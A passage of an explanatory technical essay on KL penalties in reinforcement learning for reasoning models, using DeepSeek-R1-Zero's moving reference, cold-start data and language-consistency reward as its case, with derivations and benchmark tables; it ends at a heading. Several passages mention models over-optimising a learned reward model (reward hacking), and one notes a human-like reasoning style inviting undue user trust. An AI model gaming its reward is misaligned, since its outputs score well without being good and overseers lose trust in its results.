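# Cold-start data and multi-stage training in place of a KL penalty in reasoning reinforcement learning

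## What a KL penalty does in language model training

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This produces strong reasoners, but it can also make the chain of thought hard to read, with two languages mixed in one line of argument, and leave the model poor at tasks the program doesn't check, such as writing or following instructions.

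One guard against this is a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for diverging from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. Another is multi-stage training, which adds stages before and after the reinforcement learning. The model first trains on a small set of worked examples (cold-start data). After the reinforcement learning, it trains on a larger set of filtered examples, then goes through a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewards responses people prefer. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach well known with its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Judging what those stages add requires knowing what the penalty does by itself.

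### Base models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a large body of text, so it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with stray executive orders and calendar facts. Tülu 3, an openly documented model with further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, and stops.

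Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form of that further training. Developers collect prompts with example responses and adjust the model to make each token of those responses more probable. The model generates no text during SFT. It learns the question-and-answer format and any style the examples share.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training raises or lowers their probability according to a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a rule that compares the final number with a known solution, or a test that runs the code. This reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and it does not depend on how the chain of thought reads.

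DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of the PPO algorithm common in RLHF. The model samples a group of answers to each question, and GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and, in the original version, dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two answers out of eight are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An answer's score applies equally to all its tokens, making them more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight answers are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question, even if four of the chains of thought are in clear English and four are a jumble.

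### The penalty in 2022

KL penalties became standard through RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them using SFT on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used PPO on another 31,000 prompts to train the SFT model to score highly on the reward model.

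During that last step, the objective subtracted a penalty at every token for departing from the SFT model. The reference was therefore a model that already answered questions tolerably well, rather than the raw base model. Ouyang and colleagues say the penalty was meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. A reward model only estimates what people like, and if training optimises that estimate hard enough, the language model produces responses that score well without being good. The penalty discourages it from moving that far from the SFT model.

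The KL penalty did not prevent the tuned models from falling behind GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates on text from GPT-3's original pretraining data, and labellers still preferred the new models as much as before. So in 2022, data was already helping to protect general skills, alongside a KL penalty used throughout training.

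RLVR removes part of the original reason for the penalty. A correct rule for checking a sum tests the answer directly instead of estimating human preferences, so over-optimising it is much less of a worry. Several groups dropped the penalty in 2025 partly for this reason. Another reason for the penalty remains, but explaining it takes a little mathematics.

### KL divergence and its two directions

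The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over possible responses $y$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the average, over responses drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

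The KL divergence between two models depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose that, on one maths question, a reference model gives probability 0.12 to traces that are correct and readable, 0.03 to traces that are correct but mix languages, and 0.85 to wrong traces. A second model gives 0.80 to the correct, readable traces, 0.20 to the correct, mixed ones, and zero to wrong ones, with the same relative probabilities within each correct kind as the reference. Each correct trace is 6.67 times as probable under the second model, so the divergence of the second model from the reference is log 6.67, or 1.90 nats. The divergence of the reference from the second model is infinite, because the reference gives probability 0.85 to traces that the second model never writes.

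A KL penalty uses the divergence with the model in training first and the reference second, which researchers call the reverse direction. The penalty is large when the model writes what the reference would hardly ever write, but rather small when the model stops doing things the reference does. The second model above has abandoned 85% of the reference's behaviour at a divergence of 1.90 nats. SFT works in the forward direction, with the example data first and the model second. Lambert shows this by splitting the divergence from data to model into a term that depends only on the data and a term that is exactly the usual SFT loss, so minimising the loss also minimises the divergence. The SFT loss is large when the model gives low probability to anything in the examples.

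### The objective and its optimum

Write $\pi$ for the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, $r(y)$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the KL coefficient. For a given prompt, training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

the expected reward minus the coefficient times the divergence. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near the reference and a small one gives the reward a freer hand.

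This objective has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average and take out a factor of $-\beta$:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let $Z$ be its sum over all responses, and define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

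Substituting gives $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best possible model is $\pi^*$, in which the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

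Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the weight of the evidence for each response, and the optimum is the posterior, which is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the response being good. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as a modest update, with the evidence approaching certainty as the penalty weakens.

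Korbak and colleagues use this to argue that the penalty is the essential part of the method and reward maximisation is almost incidental. Without the penalty, the best policy (reinforcement learning's word for the model in training) puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest. They call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration. Earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation had shown milder forms of it, in which fluency and variety fell. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account gives little guidance on how large the penalty's coefficient should be. This is a real gap, because with pass/fail rewards the result depends almost entirely on its size.

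### Pass/fail rewards and the filtered model

With a reward of 1 or 0 the optimum becomes very simple. Every correct trace has its reference probability multiplied by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, every wrong trace keeps its own, and then everything is rescaled. For the three kinds of trace above:

| KL coefficient | Readable, correct | Mixed, correct | Wrong | Nats from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
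| Reference model | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 1.89 |

As the coefficient shrinks, the probability of wrong traces goes to zero and the optimum approaches the 0.80 to 0.20 split. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model, which is the reference model's distribution restricted to responses that pass the check. One could sample from it without any training by running the reference model and discarding every failure. Dymetman proves that among all policies that always pass, the filtered model is closest to the reference, at a distance of $-\log A$, where $A$ is the reference model's pass rate. Here $A$ is 0.15 and the distance is the 1.90 nats computed earlier.

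The ratio of readable to mixed traces is four to one in every row of the table. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the share of correct traces that are readable is the same as in the reference model. If the reference mixes languages in a fifth of its correct traces, so does the optimal policy. The penalty even discourages removing the mixed traces, because a policy that wrote only readable correct traces would be 2.12 nats from the reference, slightly further than the filtered model, and would score slightly worse.

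Without the KL penalty, a pass/fail objective does not distinguish between policies that always answer correctly. The filtered model earns a reward of 1, as does a policy that writes only readable correct traces, one that writes only mixed-language correct traces, or one that recites a single memorised solution. Dymetman observes that expected reward is the same across all such policies, of which there are infinitely many. With a pass/fail reward, a weak KL penalty therefore serves mainly to select among them.

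### How much a weak penalty weighs

The KL penalty can break ties with a very small difference in score. A policy that produces only mixed-language correct traces, in the reference model's own proportions, has a KL divergence of $-\log 0.03$, or 3.51 nats, from the reference, compared with 1.90 for the filtered model. DeepSeek used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model it trained by reinforcement learning alone. With that coefficient, the filtered model scores 1 − 0.0019 and the mixed-language policy 1 − 0.0035, a gap of about 0.0016 when a correct answer is worth 1.

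In principle, a gap of that size still determines the outcome, because the optimum is exact, but a small difference in reward can outweigh it. If traces that mix languages reached the right answer in two more cases per thousand than readable ones, the extra reward would exceed the whole difference in penalty. A coefficient this small also does not restrain the pass rate. Dymetman gives a formula linking the coefficient to a target pass rate. For this reference model, a target of 90% corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.25, whereas at 0.001 the multiplying factor on correct traces is $e^{1000}$.

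Real traces run to thousands of tokens, and how much this changes the figure depends on where the divergence lies. The divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens. Lambert describes estimating it by sampling a response from the model in training, adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model, and taking the difference. The example treats the choice of language as a single event. That is right if the reference model, after switching to a second language, is as likely to continue in it as the trained model is. The extra divergence then comes at the switch, and the gap stays near 1.6 nats however long the trace is. If instead each token of mixed text adds 0.01 nats, a trace of 5,000 tokens adds 50 nats, and at a coefficient of 0.001 the gap grows to 0.05 of reward. That penalty would be noticeable, equal to the reward for five correct answers in a hundred.

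Some implementations divide the penalty by the number of tokens. If the reward still counts once for the whole trace, this reduces the 0.05 to 0.00001 and the single-switch gap of 0.0016 to less than a millionth. GRPO, as commonly written, averages the reward term and the penalty over tokens together, so the balance between them within one trace does not change. However, GRPO also divides the reward term by the standard deviation of the rewards, which does change the balance. For a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the weight of the reward and leaves the penalty unchanged. Without these details, the strength of the penalty is hard to judge from its coefficient.

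### What training reaches in practice

All of this describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Dymetman argues that with a small coefficient, training will often end far from it. The filtered model has to spread its probability over all the correct responses in the right proportions, which is hard for a model that writes one token at a time, whereas memorising a single correct response is easy. When the coefficient is small, any gain in pass rate outweighs any loss of resemblance to the reference, so training favours policies that are easy to learn.

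Dymetman illustrates this with a model small enough for exact calculation, which generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its last token equals its first. The model being trained chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the filtered model, which spreads its probability over nine passing sequences. At a coefficient of 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At 0.1, it put 97% on just one of those three. When Dymetman gave the model enough memory to represent the filtered model exactly, training still collapsed at small coefficients, though starting from a model trained with a moderate coefficient reduced the problem a good deal. The experiment has only 27 possible outputs, so it cannot establish how often this happens in large language models, and he offers the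 mechanism as a qualitative prediction. It does show that training with a weak penalty may not reach the optimum of the penalized objective.

In ordinary RLHF, the explicit KL penalty may not be the main thing that keeps the model close to its starting point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, adding the penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from that point, and PPO already limits the size of each step.

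Reinforcement learning seems to keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained models on new tasks with SFT and with reinforcement learning and measured how much each method degraded old skills. Forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models (R² = 0.96), and reinforcement learning matched SFT's performance on the new task with less forgetting and less divergence. They attributed this to the model learning from its own samples. Each update uses text the model was already fairly likely to write, whereas SFT trains it on examples it may have been very unlikely to write. The experiments measured lost skills but not readability, so they cover only part of what one would want an anchor to the original model to preserve.

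Staying close to the starting policy is also different from keeping its original mixture of traces. Suppose a policy consists of three adjustable scores, one for each kind of trace, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Readable correct traces start at 0.12 and mixed-language correct traces at 0.03, and exact gradient ascent raises the expected reward with no penalty. The readable kind is reinforced faster because it is more common. By the time 99% of traces pass, the mixed-language kind has fallen to about 1.4% of the output, far below the filtered model's 20%. If the two starting shares are swapped, training nearly eliminates the readable traces instead. Both outcomes earn the same reward and differ only because of the starting point. A language model is very different from three independent scores, however, and a slight difference in how often each kind passes could change the result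 in either direction.

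## DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025: a weak penalty and a moving reference

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero together with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The paper on both models, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first appeared as a short preprint and later in a revised version with more detailed settings and scores. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning without prior SFT. DeepSeek wanted to see what reasoning would develop without worked examples and worried that human examples would confine the model to human ways of solving problems.

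### The training run

DeepSeek put every training question in a short template that described a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons before answering. One pair of tags enclosed the reasoning and another the answer. DeepSeek prescribed nothing else about how the model should reason. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, in Chinese or English, and all had answers that a program could check.

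The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the markers. DeepSeek left out neural reward models because the model could over-optimise them during a long run, and because retraining them takes extra computing power.

Training with GRPO lasted 10,400 steps and took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek also ran the experiment on a smaller base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with the same KL coefficient and the same schedule for the reference model. Each step of that run used 32 questions, with 16 sampled answers to each.

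### A reference model that moved

R1-Zero had a reference model, though DeepSeek's description of its method as pure reinforcement learning can suggest otherwise. The objective included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty therefore kept the model near its initial checkpoint only for the first 400 steps, and after that near a recent version of itself. *deepseek r1 for beginners*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes only the first stage when it says the penalty keeps the model from straying too far from its initial checkpoint.

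*Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO had already suggested training in stages and resetting the reference to the latest model each time. DeepSeek did so here because the run was long. Over thousands of steps, a model learning to write long chains of thought can end up far from where it began. DeepSeek replaced the reference periodically to give the model room to explore while keeping training stable.

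DeepSeek also argues that the way PPO applies its KL penalty discourages long answers. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, and training maximises the total reward, so longer answers lose more. At 0.01 nats per token and a coefficient of 0.001, a trace of 10,000 tokens loses 0.1 of reward, ten times as much as one of 1,000. The penalty on every later token therefore counts against a decision to keep thinking. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss. In the usual token-by-token implementation, each token's penalty then adjusts only the probabilities at that token, so the model gets no signal that stopping earlier would have reduced the total penalty.

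The argument is sound, but DeepSeek says only that PPO's penalty "may" limit response length, and its published comparison of PPO and GRPO doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. In that comparison, on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default value of the setting that controls how PPO assigns credit to earlier tokens. PPO nearly caught up after DeepSeek tuned that setting, which doesn't control how PPO applies the KL penalty.

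### What 26 references add up to

The 10,400 steps divide into 26 windows of 400, each with its own reference. Suppose, unrealistically, that training reached the exact optimum of the penalised objective in every window. The optimum of each window, which is its reference reweighted by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then becomes the reference for the next:

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Applying this $K$ times, starting from the base model $\pi_0$, gives

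$$\pi_K(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/K)}.$$

This is the optimum for a fixed reference, $\pi_0$, with a coefficient of $\beta/K$. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves the same result for a related training method. For R1-Zero, 26 windows with a coefficient of 0.001 would be equivalent to one fixed reference with a coefficient of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004.

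For the three kinds of trace from the previous section, with a larger coefficient of 1, the first window raises the pass rate from 15% to 32%. Two windows give the same distribution as a fixed reference with a coefficient of 0.5. Five windows match a coefficient of 0.2, and ten match 0.1, where nearly every trace passes. The ratio of readable to mixed-language traces stays at four to one throughout, so moving the reference would not by itself make the traces less readable if every window reached its optimum.

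When training misses the optimum, the error carries over into the next reference. Suppose mixed-language traces begin at 20% of correct traces, and training accidentally raises the odds of mixing by a tenth in each window. After 26 windows, they make up 75% of correct traces. The divergence of this final mixture from the original proportions is about 0.70 nats, but the shift from the reference at the start of each window never exceeds about 0.001 nats. A fixed reference would keep pulling the model back towards the original proportions, whereas a moving one already includes the earlier shifts, so the penalty no longer counts them. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) makes the general point that updating the reference every round limits each round's movement but lets the total grow, so training in effect pursues the reward with no anchor to the original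 model.

R1-Zero's small KL coefficient also mattered. At 0.001, even the full 0.70 nats of divergence would reduce the reward by only 0.0007. Keeping the reference fixed without raising the coefficient might therefore have changed little, at least if the divergence comes from a single choice of language per trace rather than building up token by token.

### How far the run was from this ideal

Training clearly did not reach the optimum in these windows. With a coefficient as small as 0.001, a model at the first window's optimum would almost never fail a question that the base model solved even once in a million attempts. R1-Zero improved much more slowly. On the hardest problems in MATH, a standard test set, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

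GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which weakens the penalty further. With a pass/fail reward, a nominal coefficient of 0.001 acts like 0.0005 when half the answers pass and like 0.0001 when 99% do. For such a reward, the figure of 0.00004 is therefore too high by at least a factor of two. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the optimum for GRPO with pass/fail rewards and finds that it depends on the average and spread of the previous policy's rewards, so the strength of the reward changes during training.

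The penalty term itself differs from the textbook one too. For each sampled answer, GRPO computes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1,$$

which averages out to the KL divergence of the model from the reference. Training follows the gradient, however. If it differentiates this expression while holding the sampled answers fixed, the average gradient is that of the divergence in the forward direction, with the reference first. The optimum then still raises all correct traces by a common factor and leaves the ratio of readable to mixed ones alone, but the windows no longer combine into one smaller coefficient.

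Even where the mathematics holds, two methods with the same optimum can produce different policies in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same equivalence and tests it in RLHF. Resetting the reference and lowering the coefficient matched on the reward model's score, but resetting achieved significantly higher true reward, which the reward model only estimates. A moving reference may therefore be a better way to loosen the penalty than a smaller coefficient. However, that experiment concerned errors in a learned reward and did not test whether chains of thought stayed readable. The figure of 0.00004 is best taken as a sign that the penalty constrained R1-Zero very weakly to its base model.

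### What the model gained

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The first preprint reported a final score of 71.0%, which many accounts still quote. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's instruction-tuned version of the same base model, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero also beat V3 on graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 59.1% on GPQA Diamond) and competitive programming (50.0% against 36.2% on LiveCodeBench).

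R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and it went back to check its work more often. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" and found five to seven times as many as at the start. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek had replaced the reference model 20 times by then.

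This supports DeepSeek's case for a weak penalty and a moving reference. A KL penalty discourages useful and harmful changes alike. If the base model rarely stops to recheck a calculation, a penalty for diverging from that model discourages rechecking just as it discourages switching into Chinese. As the run went on, the moving reference came to include both kinds of change.

The outcome also depended on the base model. The Qwen2.5-32B run reached only 47.0% on AIME 2024 with the same coefficient and schedule. DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

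### Skills lost and skills never taught

DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and often mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the models, notes the same problems. R1-Zero's responses could also lack formatting to highlight the answer for a user, and after the reasoning they gave only the final result. DeepSeek gives no figures for these problems, including how often R1-Zero or its base model mixed languages.

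The benchmark scores are more precise. R1-Zero's weakest results are far below those of DeepSeek-V3, but V3 had been through instruction tuning and R1-Zero had not, so the gap alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning destroyed the missing skills. Finding out what it took away requires comparing R1-Zero with its own base model, and the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives that model's scores on some of the tests.

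| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1 | 88.8 | 88.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 89.0 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 90.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 20.1 | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 58.6 | 46.6 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | not given | 24.7 | 70.0 |
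| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | not given | 53.6 | 85.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | not given | 12.2 | 49.6 |

R1-Zero's scores for knowledge and reading comprehension match or exceed those of its base model, despite the weak KL penalty. In 2022, InstructGPT had got worse at reading comprehension even with a KL penalty throughout training. The two models differ too much for a fair comparison, but R1-Zero shows that general knowledge can survive a long training run with almost no constraint to stay close to the base model.

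IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, such as summarising a text in XML in fewer than four sentences. R1-Zero scored 39.5 points below V3. The base model was already 27.5 points below V3, so about 70% of the gap reflects training that R1-Zero never had. The other 12 points are a decline from the base model.

Even the 12 points may overstate the loss, because the template can change a base model's performance before any training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested a range of base models, including DeepSeek's, and found that an unsuitable template can destroy a model's reasoning ability until reinforcement learning rebuilds it. R1-Zero had spent 10,400 steps learning one rigid layout, and part of its decline on IF-Eval may have occurred because that habit interfered with producing other layouts.

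AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are harder to interpret. On both, another model picks the better of two responses to the same request. DeepSeek showed this judge only the part after the reasoning, so that long traces wouldn't influence its choice. If R1-Zero's final part was as bare there as on mathematics problems, the judge saw a terse result where V3 gave a full reply. The score of 24.7 would then be weak evidence of how well R1-Zero could write. It also can't show that training made the model worse, because there is no score for the base model. On Aider-Polyglot, the model must return its code edits in a set format. Given how well R1-Zero did on LiveCodeBench, its 12.2 may again reflect format more than programming ability.

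### What a strong anchor could have saved

A strong penalty towards DeepSeek-V3-Base could have preserved only what that model already did. On IF-Eval, preserving its performance perfectly would have given R1-Zero a score of about 58.6, closing only 12 points of its 39.5-point gap to V3. R1-Zero's reward did not train it to follow instructions, and its reference models had not been trained to do so either. OpenAI's penalty in 2022 could preserve more because its reference model had already been through SFT.

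A KL penalty could more plausibly have reduced language mixing. A base model given a page of English will usually continue in English, so a strong penalty at each token would discourage a switch. But once a trace has switched, the base model may well continue in the mixed style, because it is trained to continue whatever text it is given, and the penalty for mixing would then shrink. The penalty also would not have supplied the missing explanations and layout, which the base model had never learned to provide routinely.

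A strong KL penalty toward a fixed reference, applied to the whole run, might have preserved some readability, but it would also have discouraged the long, self-checking traces that came with R1-Zero's gains in mathematics. DeepSeek did not report such a run, so it is unknown how much readability the penalty would have preserved or how far it would have lowered the AIME score.

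## Cold-start data and the first reinforcement learning stage

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces mixed languages and its answers lacked explanation. DeepSeek responded by returning to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuning it on a small set of tidied R1-Zero traces, rather than by tightening the KL penalty. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the fine-tuned model Dev1 and the model after reinforcement learning Dev2.

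### How DeepSeek made the examples

DeepSeek collected thousands of varied reasoning problems and sampled several traces for each from R1-Zero at a temperature of 1.0. That temperature leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, while a lower one favours the most likely tokens. DeepSeek kept a trace only if its final answer was correct and its format was readable. For mathematics, it used a symbolic algebra library to compare the answer with the known solution, so that equivalent expressions such as x(x + 1) and x² + x counted as the same. It also used simple rules to remove traces that contained repetition or mixed languages.

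DeepSeek took 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. These contest sites do not publish their tests, so DeepSeek used an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generate candidate tests. It discarded the tests that known correct submissions failed, then kept only the remaining tests that incorrect submissions failed.

The traces that passed still did not read as DeepSeek wanted, so human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek used these rewrites in a prompt to have a language model produce more in the same style. DeepSeek-V3 polished the reasoning and was told to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question" to remove any remaining language mixing. R1-Zero had given only a result after its reasoning, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short worked solution for the user, with instructions to add no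 step or conclusion that the trace did not contain. For trivial sums such as 1 + 1, it wrote brief traces modelled on a few examples. People checked the machine-written text, and DeepSeek then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the resulting data for two to three passes.

A KL penalty could not have selected for readable traces, because its optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of readable to mixed traces. Discarding the mixed traces and fine-tuning on the rest changes that ratio directly. Starting again from the base model also dropped R1-Zero's other habits, along with any skills that the examples did not show.

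Rewriting the traces risks removing their false starts and corrections. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) had this problem while building a dataset to teach models to reason in Greek, as they describe in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. When they asked for a translation of a chain of thought, the translator returned a tidy summary. They therefore had a model solve each question afresh in Greek and kept the trace if the answer was right. DeepSeek says it preferred traces that work out what the problem asks, then reason in detail with reflection and verification. This preference should guard against the same loss, but DeepSeek published no comparison of traces before and after rewriting.

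### A first-person style, and how much data

DeepSeek describes its motive as mainly product design. It says users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning resembles a person thinking in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while DeepSeek-R1 more often writes "I".

DeepSeek also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It says the vivid reasoning mainly reflects heuristics that its engineers built in, and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* urges similar caution about studies of R1's human-like reasoning, because data curation and SFT may have produced much of the resemblance. The cold start made traces easier to follow and separately gave them a voice that people like, but that voice is not evidence that the reasoning is sound. DeepSeek also concedes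 that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond "current human priors", which the rewriting could remove.

DeepSeek reports "thousands" of cold-start examples, while Lambert puts the number at more than 100,000. Both could be true if each problem contributed many traces, since 5,000 problems with 20 surviving traces each would make 100,000. But DeepSeek's figure is safer to use because it is first-hand and fits the company's other remarks. DeepSeek also calls the data a small amount and attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the dataset's limited size.

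### What the cold start taught

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| AIME 2024 (American school mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
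| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 |

Dev1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero. Its IF-Eval score is also 13 points above the base model's, so the cold start added skill that a KL penalty toward the base model could not have supplied. On Arena-Hard, Dev1 scores 23 points higher than R1-Zero. Part of that gain probably comes from the worked solutions it now writes after its reasoning, because the judge saw only that text.

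Dev1 scores 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 12.5 points below it on SimpleQA. Dev1 was trained from the base model rather than from R1-Zero, so these gaps do not measure losses from the cold start. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's run, and SFT on a small dataset produced about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, Dev1 scored slightly below the base model's 20.1.

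### The language reward

The first reinforcement learning stage used much the same settings as R1-Zero's run, including the weak KL penalty and the moving reference. It also used a looser clip ratio than usual. In GRPO, as in PPO, this ratio sets how far an update can change a sampled output's probability before further change stops improving the training objective. PPO's usual upper limit is 1.2 times the old probability. DeepSeek set the ratio to 10, which raised the upper limit to 11 times and effectively removed the lower one. DeepSeek says lower ratios cut off the learning signal for too many tokens and hurt performance.

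DeepSeek introduced a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, and added it directly to the rest of the reward. For example, if the trace for an English question contains 900 English words and 100 Chinese words, the language reward is 0.9. If a correct answer earns 1, the total is 1.9, compared with 2.0 for a correct answer reasoned entirely in English. A correct answer reasoned entirely in Chinese earns 1.0, as does a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English, so the two faults reduce the reward equally.

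GRPO can make the effect stronger than these numbers suggest. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct, but four have traces entirely in English and four have traces with a tenth of their words in Chinese. With a pass/fail reward alone, GRPO would give every answer a score of zero. With the language reward added, the totals are 2.0 and 1.9, with a mean of 1.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the English traces score +1 and the mixed ones −1. The scores would be the same if only one word in a hundred in the mixed traces were Chinese, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, however small it is. On questions the model always answers correctly, the language reward therefore provides the entire training signal.

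It matters much less on problems where some answers are still wrong. If half the answers are wrong, and half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones mix languages, correct English traces score +1.09 and correct mixed-language traces score +0.90.

The language reward also moves the optimal policy away from the reference model's ratio of readable to mixed-language traces. A reward difference of 0.1 multiplies this ratio by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.1, a ratio of four to one becomes about eleven to one. With DeepSeek's 0.001, the factor is $e^{100}$, so the optimal policy produces almost no mixed traces. A strong KL penalty would have worked against the language reward by keeping the model close to the reference model's ratio.

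### From Dev1 to Dev2

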